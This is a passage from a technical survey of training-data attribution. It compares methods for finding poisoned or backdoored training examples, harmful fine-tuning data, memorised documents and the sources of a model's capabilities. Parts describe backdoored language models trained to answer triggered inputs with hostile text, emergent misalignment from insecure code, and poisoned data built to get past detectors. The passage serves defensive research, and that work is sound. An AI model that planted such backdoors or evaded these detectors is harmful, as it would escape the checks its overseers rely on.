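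Searching without a query is harder because it requires similarities among all the documents instead of one row of scores, and those similarities don't show which group is bad. Training data contains many small, tight groups that are harmless, such as legal notices or football results. Suppose a collection forms 1,000 groups, one of them poisoned, and a test catches the poisoned group but also flags 5% of the others. The auditor would then have about 51 groups to read to find the poisoned one.

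### Searching without an example

Early work on this problem mostly concerned image classifiers with backdoors. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all "dog", and the trained model then calls anything with that pattern a dog. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that such a model has different reasons for giving real dogs and triggered images the same label, so their activations should differ. The method works as follows:

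1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and separate them by label.
3. Reduce the activations to a few dimensions.
4. Split each label's activations into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether the split looks like poisoning.

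The last step is difficult because k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. One check is the silhouette score, which is high when the two clusters are well separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried this check on natural backdoors, which are patterns that change the predictions of a network nobody has attacked. The scores didn't distinguish image sets with these patterns from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious.

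*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for an unusual direction instead of two clusters. For each label, the method subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it. This works because a shared trigger shifts all the poisoned images the same way. If a share ε of the images shifts by a distance d, the variance along that direction grows by

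ε(1 − ε)d²

Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the images shift by 6. The variance in the direction of the shift rises to 2.71, so the direction stands out. But if clean images had a variance of 4 in another direction, perhaps because some have dark backgrounds and others light ones, the method would choose that direction and remove the wrong images. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that the paper hadn't tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

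### A backdoor or an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that finding poisoned training data has no general solution. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to label other things in hats as cats. An ordinary data set could contain cats in hats by chance, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. Some triggers don't need an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an unmodified ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

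Any detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about how backdoors differ from ordinary features. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned examples separating from clean ones in the model's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves after adding one more such example to the training data. An effective backdoor must be strong at some point as poisoned examples are added, because the model does badly on triggered images without them and well with them.

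They estimated strength with datamodels, whose coefficients form a table of how much each training image helps every other one. Images that share a strong feature help one another, so the method searches for the group whose members have the largest total effect on one another. An exact search would take too long, so the method starts from many random groups, swaps images in and out as long as this improves the total, and scores each image by how often it ends up in the final groups.

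Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each, they trained 100,000 models to fit the datamodels, removed the most suspicious images and retrained. For four of the attacks, the table shows the retrained models' accuracy on images with the trigger. High accuracy means the backdoor no longer works.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Datamodels |
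|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% poisoned | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

Of these three defences, only datamodels worked against all eight attacks. A fourth defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, did slightly better than datamodels on six attacks but worse on the other two.

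The assumption about strength failed at first in another test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Random halves of the data contained more poisoned images than the backdoor needed, so adding one more made no difference and the estimated strength was close to zero. Even when the true poisoned group was known, strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, raised the AUC to 0.99.

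### What this means for language models

These detectors don't transfer easily to language models. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), activation clustering and spectral signatures are suited to detecting poisons that share a target label and form a separate cluster. Some newer filters for language models look for an explicit trigger and a fixed response. Harmful training data may have none of these properties.

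*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on models that summarise text, makes another assumption, that poisoned examples have an unusually large effect on the model. It computes each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-ranked examples to a second filter, which checks their meaning. The method needs no example of the bad behaviour. The influence step took less than an hour on one GPU for models with 400 million weights. But clean documents can also have large gradients, so a high influence score alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

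No published study seems to have used the loss kernel, the local Bayesian influence function (BIF) or susceptibilities to search training data for poisoned documents. In the closest work, Keenan and colleagues use the BIF's covariances to check inputs to a finished model. Their method needs a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. It perturbs the weights, records the loss on the model's own answer to a new input, and correlates that loss with the losses on the trusted examples. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend on directions in weight space that hardly affect normal examples, so an input that activates it should have a low correlation with the trusted examples.

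Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models they had trained to reply with a hostile sentence when a trigger was present. The correlations separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUC above 0.98 in every test. In one test, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The best of four activation-based detectors had an AUC of 0.76 on that test. The researchers also mapped the pairwise correlations for a model with two backdoors, and the inputs for each backdoor formed their own cluster, separate from normal inputs.

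Running the same calculation on a whole training set would take a lot of compute, and rare poisons may be harder to find. On image classifiers, the method's average rating was 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned and 0.63 when 0.1% was, on a scale where a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. Part of the drop may come from the backdoors being weaker at 0.1%, which leaves a defence less to prevent.

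An attacker who knows how a detector works can design poisoned data to get past it. A detector that performs well against standard attacks may therefore still miss data designed to evade it.

### Searching from a harmful answer

Activation similarity did far better than gradients at finding harmful training examples in an early test on language models, where each search started from a harmful answer. In their 2024 paper on influence functions, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mixture of 20 harmful exchanges and 230 ordinary ones, then used new harmful exchanges as queries. The table shows how often the top result was harmful and what share of the top 20 results were harmful.

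| Measure | Llama 2 7B, top result | Llama 2 7B, top 20 | Mistral 7B, top result | Mistral 7B, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| Influence function (DataInf) | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

A random ranking would get 8% in every column. RepSim almost always found one harmful example, but on Mistral it found only about three of the 20. It did better in a backdoor test with up to five different triggers in the data, where at least 88.9% of its top results had the same trigger as the query.

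One query was a request for step-by-step instructions for insider trading. RepSim's top result was a request for step-by-step instructions for identity theft, while the gradient methods returned texts about recycling paper and linear regression. RepSim's result is clearly better, but it shares the query's wording as well as its harmful intent. The gradient methods also didn't normalise gradient length, and this omission is a known weakness when they are applied to language models. The test therefore doesn't show whether gradient cosine, which does normalise length, would do better, or whether RepSim can tell harmful examples from harmless ones with similar wording.

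### DATE-LM and the trouble with refusals

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested both questions in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. For each of three sources of unsafe exchanges (ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench), they added 66 to 97 unsafe exchanges to 10,000 ordinary chats and fine-tuned three models on the result. They scored each training example by its average similarity to the queries, which were 10 to 30 other exchanges from the same source.

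They graded the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of results so far that are unsafe, and recall is the share of all unsafe examples found so far. AUPRC is roughly the average precision at the points where an unsafe example appears. If the only three unsafe examples rank first, second and tenth, the precision at those points is 1, 1 and 0.3, so the AUPRC is about 0.77. In their experiment, a random ranking would score below 0.01 because less than 1% of the training data was unsafe.

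In a second version of the test, Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows averages over the three sources. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful exchanges from their text, so its scores don't depend on the model under study.

| Measure | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, refusals added | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals added |
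|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 | 0.326 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

RepSim was nearly perfect on Llama-3.1-8B without the refusals, but LESS was slightly better on Pythia-1B in both versions. The results also varied by source. On Pythia-1B without refusals, gradient cosine scored 1.000 on JailbreakBench and 0.106 on ToxicChat.

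A measure that ranked all the unsafe examples and refusals above everything else, but didn't separate the two, would have a precision of about 97/163 on ToxicChat, 66/187 on XSTest-response and 70/170 on JailbreakBench, for an average of 0.45. RepSim's 0.585 on Llama-3.1-8B is only modestly better, so most of its success before refusals were added must have come from detecting the kind of request rather than whether the model had complied.

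For openly harmful text, a classifier is therefore the better first tool, though WildGuard doesn't always score highest. On ToxicChat with refusals, it scored 0.551, while RepSim on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.602.

The choice of query can matter more than the choice of measure. The queries in the table used responses from the benchmark data. When Jiao and colleagues replaced these with Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses, the AUPRC of gradient cosine fell from 1.000 to 0.003 on JailbreakBench and from 0.647 to 0.006 on XSTest-response, which is no better than chance. LESS and EK-FAC failed in the same way. An auditor investigating a real incident would start from the model's own response, so gradient methods would probably be less useful in practice than the main results suggest. Jiao and colleagues don't report this test for RepSim.

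### Does removing the top results make the model safer?

To test whether removing the examples each method found would fix the model, Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top 30 examples, retrained the models and had GPT-4o grade their responses to harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's responses got the worst possible grade in the version of the experiment without added refusals.

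| Removed before training | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| RepSim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Individual figures are noisy. Removing RepSim's top 30 examples appears to make the model worse on JailbreakBench, although nearly all of those must have been unsafe. On ToxicChat, removing LESS's top 30 examples appears to work better than removing every unsafe example. Each figure is an average over five sets of responses, but averaging doesn't remove the randomness of training.

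Across three models and three sources, removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest gave the lowest rate of the four methods tested in all nine cases, even though RepSim had ranked the unsafe examples better on two of the three models. This may be because RepSim, which compares representations, finds more of the unsafe examples, while LESS, which estimates influence, finds the ones that affect the model most. A high AUPRC therefore doesn't guarantee a safer model after retraining.

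*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to identify training data that contributes to toxic outputs, then suppresses its effect during training instead of removing the data.

### RepT: combining activations and gradients

Activation similarity lacks information about the target, and weight gradients are expensive and sensitive to response length. RepT, which Li and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on tracing bad outputs, tries to avoid both problems. It represents each example by two vectors joined end to end:

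[h, s]

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The vector h describes the request, and s describes how the model's internal state would have to change to produce the response. RepT takes both from one layer and compares examples by cosine similarity.

The dot product of two such RepT vectors is h · h′ + s · s′, so a strong match in one part can make up for a weak match in the other. The dot product of two gradients for a layer's weights instead multiplies the two similarities, so a high score requires both to match. RepT doesn't rescale the two parts, so the part with larger numbers has more effect on the score.

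Li and colleagues tested RepT on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In one test, 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. In another, they planted a backdoor by adding a two-letter trigger to 250 of 5,000 prompts and changing the sentiment of their responses. RepT's AUPRC was at least 0.997 in every case. LESS scored 0.59 to 0.73 on the harmful examples but only 0.05 to 0.11 on the backdoor, where chance is 0.05.

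RepT also scaled well. On Llama 2 70B, 98.5% of its top 100 results were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS, and the two methods took about the same time. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B instead of using LoRA, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

These results don't show how much RepT improves on activations alone, because the comparison didn't include RepSim. In a test on harmful examples, h and s together did better than either alone. But the ordinary examples in that test came from a general instruction data set, with no refusals added as look-alikes. A request has the same h whether the model complies or refuses, so only s could separate the two cases. The main experiments also don't test whether removing RepT's top results and retraining would fix the model.

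### Harmful data that looks harmless

Classifiers such as WildGuard can't be expected to find training data whose text contains nothing openly harmful, such as insecure code. Training on insecure code can lead a model to give malicious advice. This is an example of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect a model's harmful answers to the insecure code it was fine-tuned on. They took two models that others had fine-tuned and collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then ranked 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. The insecure examples tended to rank higher, with an AUC of 0.865 for the Mistral model but only 0.604 for the Qwen model.

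The secure examples look like the insecure ones, so shared format is unlikely to explain the Mistral result. The same test gave an AUC of 0.431 on the original Mistral model, before it was trained on insecure code, so the link seems to appear during that training. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen, because the original model already scored 0.552. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247. Secure code usually ranked higher, so an auditor who relied on that ranking would have removed mostly the wrong examples.

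They also filtered Tulu 3, a real data set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses the gradients as *LoRIF* does but skips the curvature correction and uses only the last four transformer blocks. Computing all the gradients with a small Qwen model took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They compared the examples' gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another data set, removed the 20% of examples with the most similar gradients, and trained four models on the rest.

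The table shows the success rate, averaged over three training runs, of an attack that adds an optimised string to harmful requests. The language-model judge rated each example's safety from its text and removed the 20% it rated least safe.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient method's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
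| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

This is better evidence than a ranking score because it measures the effect on the trained model. The gradient filter also gave the lowest attack success rate on all four models for a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Scores on general, coding and maths tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. But the models remained easy to attack, and removing more data didn't help. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% of the data gave an attack success rate of 39.0%, slightly higher than removing nothing.

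Reddy and colleagues didn't test an activation-based filter, so their experiment doesn't show that gradients are the best measure for this job. They did test an earlier gradient method that subtracts similarity to safe responses from similarity to harmful responses to the same requests. The subtraction should cancel out whatever the two kinds of response share, including the topic. With their version of this method, the success rates were 46.3%, 35.3%, 49.0% and 9.3%, all higher than with the simpler filter.

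The simpler filter still seems to confuse refusals with harmful responses. It removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 meant to teach models to handle harmful requests safely. That is twice its overall removal rate, and one of the removed examples was a one-sentence refusal. The models became harder to attack anyway, so the filter must also have removed data that made them less safe. Reddy and colleagues found, for example, that it removed maths solutions containing Python error messages at 1.71 times the usual rate for their part of the data. They don't claim that these examples cause the harm, and nobody has yet removed only those examples and retrained to test this.

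## Which measure finds memorised documents?

A model has memorised a document if it does well on it only because the document was in the training data. The usual way to measure this, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019, compares two averages:

memorisation of A = average performance on A when the training data includes A − average performance on A when it doesn't

For a classifier, performance is the probability that a trained model predicts A's label correctly. For a language model, it can be the negative of the loss. The averages are over training runs with different random choices, so the score describes a training procedure rather than a single trained model. This kind of memorisation is called counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened without the document.

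Suppose a document ends with a four-digit door code that counts as one token. A model that hasn't seen the document can only guess, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 9.2. If training on the document raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7, so memorisation is 8.5. The Canberra document would probably score close to zero, because many other documents state the same fact.

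### Estimating memorisation by retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020) found a way to score every example without a separate set of training runs for each one. They trained thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data and, for each image, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked this shortcut on 150 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The estimates closely tracked the scores from leaving out one image at a time.

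*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the method to text, using 400 retrained models. Documents with high scores contained rare information that other documents didn't convey. Documents with low scores also had little influence on any single validation document.

### Memorisation and recitation

People also call a text memorised if the model can recite it. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. A model might recite a famous speech that appears in thousands of documents, although removing any one of them would change almost nothing. If training raised the probability of the door code to only 0.1, the model would rarely produce the code, but memorisation would still be 6.9.

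Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both properties. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, each containing an original and four copies with one token of the answer replaced. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B 1,000 times, each time on a random half of these records, and estimated the influence of every record on every other.

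| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records that were easiest to extract had lower memorisation scores, because the model could learn nearly the same answer from their copies. A privacy audit that relied on counterfactual memorisation would underestimate the risk of extraction.

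The last row suggests fixing this by looking for other examples that influence an example almost as much as it influences itself. In CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found an image whose influence on itself was 0.6680, while a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. Activation similarity should find such pairs without retraining, since near-duplicates usually have similar activations. For texts that differ by one token, a search for shared strings would also work, without needing a model.

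### Comparing a document with itself

Counterfactual memorisation is a document's influence on itself, so the corresponding scores are on the diagonal of the score matrix. Each measure has a different diagonal:

| Measure | Score of an example with itself |
|---|---|
| Activation cosine, gradient cosine, loss correlation | Always 1 |
| Activation dot product | Squared length of the activation vector |
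| Gradient dot product | Squared length of the gradient |
| Influence function | g · H⁻¹ g |
| Loss kernel | Variance of the loss under perturbation |

Normalising usually helps with grouping documents, but it makes the diagonal useless. The unnormalised gradient scores on the diagonal are called self-influence. There is only one per document, so they take much less compute than a full matrix.

A linear model with squared loss shows how well these diagonals match the definition, because there is an exact formula for removing an example. Let e be the error on an example when the model trains without it. Training on the example shrinks the error to (1 − c)e, where c is the example's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for inputs unlike the rest of the data. With a loss of half the squared error:

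- **Memorisation:** ½e² − ½(1 − c)²e²
- **Self-influence (influence function):** c(1 − c)²e²
- **Loss variance:** c(1 − c)²e² + c²/2

The loss variance assumes that the loss kernel samples with the summed training loss, β = 1 and no localisation.

| Example | c | e | Memorisation | Self-influence | Loss variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly typical input, surprising target | 0.1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
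| Unusual input, surprising target | 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Very unusual input, surprising target | 0.99 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | 0.49 |
| Very unusual input, predictable target | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

Self-influence is fairly accurate for the first example but almost zero for the third, which the model has memorised most. The model fits that example so closely that hardly any gradient remains. Loss variance still detects it, but gives the same score to an unusual example that the model would have predicted correctly even without training on it.

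Leverage can also be calculated from activations. In this model, c is proportional to the squared length of the whitened activation vector, if whitening doesn't subtract the mean. That length can identify isolated examples, but it can't show whether the model needed to train on them to get them right.

Loss variance has less of an advantage in language models because, when the perturbations are small, it shrinks as fast as the squared gradient. For the loss to vary much, the perturbations would have to be large enough to disrupt the memorised prediction.

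### Using earlier checkpoints

TracIn adds up gradient products over several checkpoints, so an example's self-influence can include gradients from before the model fitted it. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) tested this by ranking the handwritten digits in MNIST by self-influence to find wrong labels, using a network with 800,000 weights.

| Method | Average precision | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
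| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 94.0% | 5 seconds |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 98.7% | 42 seconds |
| Influence function, iterative | 95.0% | 4,900 seconds |

Using earlier checkpoints helped more than correcting for curvature and took far less time. The choice of layers also matters. In a translation model, an influence-function method found mismatched sentence pairs with an average precision of 54.4% using all layers, but 28.5% using only the last three decoder layers. This may be because much of the memorisation happens before the last layer, as Feldman and Zhang suggested for images.

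Self-influence can miss some kinds of memorised detail. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether image classifiers had memorised a feature that occurred only once in the training data. On 30 MNIST examples, the correlation between memorisation and TracIn self-influence was 0.43. The correlation was not strong on two other image sets, where models often memorised features in images with low self-influence.

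Ranking documents by plain self-influence would also put many short ones at the top, whether or not the model had memorised them, because shorter documents tend to have larger gradients.

### Curvature around the input

Curvature can also mean how sharply the loss bends when the input, rather than the weights, changes. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed this as a memorisation score for images. They nudge every pixel up or down at random, measure how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changes, and average the squared change over ten nudges and all training epochs (passes through the data). The score needs only one training run.

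Averaging over epochs matters because input curvature also fades. It rises while the model learns to classify the training images, then falls as the model becomes more confident, because very confident predictions hardly respond to small changes in the input. But the curvature from a single epoch, just before overfitting began, matched the retraining estimates as closely as the running average did.

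Garg and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet between their scores and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. Some of this similarity is expected by chance, because both sets of scores are mostly positive and the cosine doesn't subtract the mean. Two unrelated lists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.75. Real memorisation scores are more skewed, which lowers the chance level, but a rank correlation would be easier to interpret.

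Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, report rank correlations with memorisation scores for several inexpensive substitutes:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Extra time, relative to one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, averaged over training | −0.80 | −0.91 | 17% and 8% |
| Input curvature, averaged over training | 0.69 | 0.70 | 197% and 243% |
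| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16% and 3% |

Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The correlation is negative because models tend to learn memorised examples late. Tracking confidence during training beat input curvature on both data sets and took far less time, although it doesn't compare examples by activations, gradients or perturbations.

Holdout retraining fine-tunes the finished model on unseen data and measures how much its predictions on each training example change. It resembles a perturbation-based measure with a single perturbation, but it doesn't try to keep the training loss low. Its moderate correlations are some indirect evidence that perturbations can reveal memorisation.

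Input curvature does have a theoretical link to memorisation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove under certain assumptions that

memorisation ≤ (input curvature)/L + constant

where L is the largest possible loss. The curvature in this formula belongs to a model trained without the example, whereas the practical score uses a model trained with it. The constant also includes error terms multiplied by the number of training examples. Memorisation can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the constant is well below 1. Even then, an upper bound allows an example to have high curvature and no memorisation.

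In a follow-up on image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images. On a set of faces, the average curvature for training images diverged from the average for validation images as copying began to accelerate. But an individual image's curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it. A score can therefore detect that a model is memorising without identifying which examples it copies most.

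### Memorisation in the curvature of the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation in the weights instead of scoring individual examples. They started from the finding that the loss on a memorised example often curves sharply, because small changes to the weights destroy the memorised answer. But different memorised examples tend to use different directions in weight space, so these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over the data.

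Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and a curvature of 1 along a direction that all of them share. Averaged over the examples, the curvature is 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorised details first and leave shared abilities mostly intact.

To test this, Merullo and colleagues edited the language model OLMo-2 7B:

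1. Record the input activations and backward signals of the multilayer perceptron weights on about 20 million tokens.
2. Use K-FAC, the approximation that EK-FAC refines, to split each weight matrix into directions and sort them by curvature.
3. In three layers, keep the directions with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and remove the rest.

Before the curvature edit, the model could recite 99.9% of both a set of memorised training passages and a set of historical quotations. The edit reduced this to 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. A competing method that trains on known memorised texts reduced it to 6.0% and 60.0%, so the curvature edit worked much better on the quotations, which neither method had targeted.

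The edit also affected some abilities more than others. The model scored 95 to 106% of its original results on logical reasoning, 74 to 86% on recalling facts without a source, and 66 to 74% on maths. In one example, it wrote the same chain of reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly. Arithmetic may rely on memorised answers, or it may use a general mechanism stored in a few specialised directions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

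Curvature also wasn't essential to removing recitation. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, reduced the two recitation rates to 3.0% and 17.5%, though it did worse than the curvature edit on quotations in a smaller model. Merullo and colleagues needed known memorised texts to select the layers for both edits.

The same directions might help find memorised documents. At one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions an average of 23.1% more strongly than other text did. Merullo and colleagues don't report how well this difference separates individual memorised documents from others. Their test also measures recitation, so it could miss memorised documents that the model doesn't recite.

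If memorised details are stored in flat directions, an influence function should detect them well, because dividing by the curvature magnifies those directions. Heavy damping would remove much of this advantage. This could be a reason to use less damping when looking for memorisation than when grouping documents, but no one seems to have tested it.

### Mislabelled examples as a test case

Researchers can test memorisation scores by planting wrong labels in the training data. If a model predicts a random wrong label, it has probably memorised that example, since a model trained without it would usually predict something else. However, an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with 10% random labels had learned only 81.6% of the planted labels they tested. Models also memorise rare examples with correct labels, so the planted labels are not an exact list of what a model has memorised.

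Adam and colleagues used this approach to test the diagonal of the loss kernel. They mislabelled 1,000 ImageNet training images and trained Inception-v1 on the result. The average loss variance was 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. Ranking by loss variance separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.958. The mislabelled images also formed their own cluster on a map of the kernel.

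This is the most direct evidence that loss variance can detect memorisation, but Adam and colleagues don't compare it with gradients, activations or even the ordinary loss. If the model hadn't fully learned the wrong labels, high loss alone might have identified the mislabelled images. An AUC of 0.958 means that a mislabelled image ranks below about 4% of the correctly labelled ones on average, which would be more than 50,000 images in a training set of nearly 1.3 million.

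Input curvature separated mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from the rest with an AUC of 0.974 when 1% of labels were wrong and 0.929 when 10% were. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.909 and 0.843. When Garg and colleagues trained on ImageNet without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 45 of the 100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels. Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed these duplicates. No classifier can predict both labels for two identical images, so if a model picks each label equally often, each image's memorisation score would be at most 0.5.

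Activations can find wrong labels by comparing an example with its neighbours instead of with itself. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, use activations from just before the output layer:

1. Find the examples most similar to the suspect in a separate labelled set of about 1,000 examples.
2. Count how many of them have the same label as the suspect.
3. Flag the suspect if few of them do.

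They fine-tuned BERT to sort web search snippets into eight subjects, using data with planted label errors. For each method, they then removed the 20% of examples with the most suspicious scores and retrained the model. The table shows its test accuracy for random errors, errors that always replace a class with the same wrong class, and errors concentrated in a tight cluster of examples.

| Method | Random | Swapped classes | Concentrated |
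|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 88.64% | 82.50% | 79.38% |
| Activation cosine | 89.43% | 85.00% | 81.53% |
| Gradient cosine | 73.81% | 83.33% | 82.23% |
| Influence function | 83.24% | 81.71% | 79.51% |
| Low confidence in the given label | 86.05% | 87.36% | 78.02% |

Activation cosine was the only method in the table that improved accuracy for all three kinds of error, though it was best for only one. On film reviews, activation cosine, gradient cosine, the influence function and confidence all improved accuracy for every kind of error.

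The gradient methods in this test compared each suspect with a reference set, so the results are little evidence about self-influence. The activation method relies on neighbours' labels, unlike plain activation similarity. Pretraining documents have no such labels, so the method can't be used directly to find memorised text.

### Choosing a measure without a direct comparison

No published study seems to have compared activation, gradient and perturbation-based measures against retraining estimates of memorisation. The results on mislabelled images and text come from different models and data sets, so they can't show which type of measure is best.

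For classifiers, average confidence during training has the strongest support among the scores that take little compute. It is less suited to pretraining, where a model may see a document only once and its loss may not have been recorded at several stages. If checkpoints are available, TracIn self-influence, corrected for document length, is a reasonable choice for language models. This recommendation is an inference from the test on handwritten digits and from the way gradients shrink.

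If only the finished model is available, loss variance under large enough perturbations may detect some memorised documents that self-influence misses. The linear model and the ImageNet test make this plausible, but neither establishes it for language models. A separate search for near-duplicates is worthwhile whichever score an auditor uses, because a document with several copies can have a low memorisation score and still be easy to extract.

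## Which measure finds the sources of a capability?

A capability can be a fact the model can recall or a skill it can apply to new cases. A fact, such as the year a certain library opened, may appear in only a few documents, and those documents have to mention both the library and the year. A skill, such as finding the slope of a line, can come from thousands of documents. A textbook page, a forum answer and a few lines of JavaScript can all help teach it without containing the query's numbers or many of its words.

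A good measure should therefore give different results for facts and skills. For a fact, it should rank the documents that state the fact high for that fact and low for unrelated ones. For a skill, it should rank much the same documents high for every question that needs the skill. Each of these documents may have only a tiny effect, so confirming the sources of a skill means removing the whole group and retraining.

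### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar, their gradient method, on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They searched the model's whole training set and graded each method's top ten documents in two ways. First, a separate language model judged whether the documents stated the fact. It was wrong on about one in eight of the passages they checked by hand. Second, a tail-patch test measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose after one more training step on a single document.

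| Method | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Text-embedding model | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

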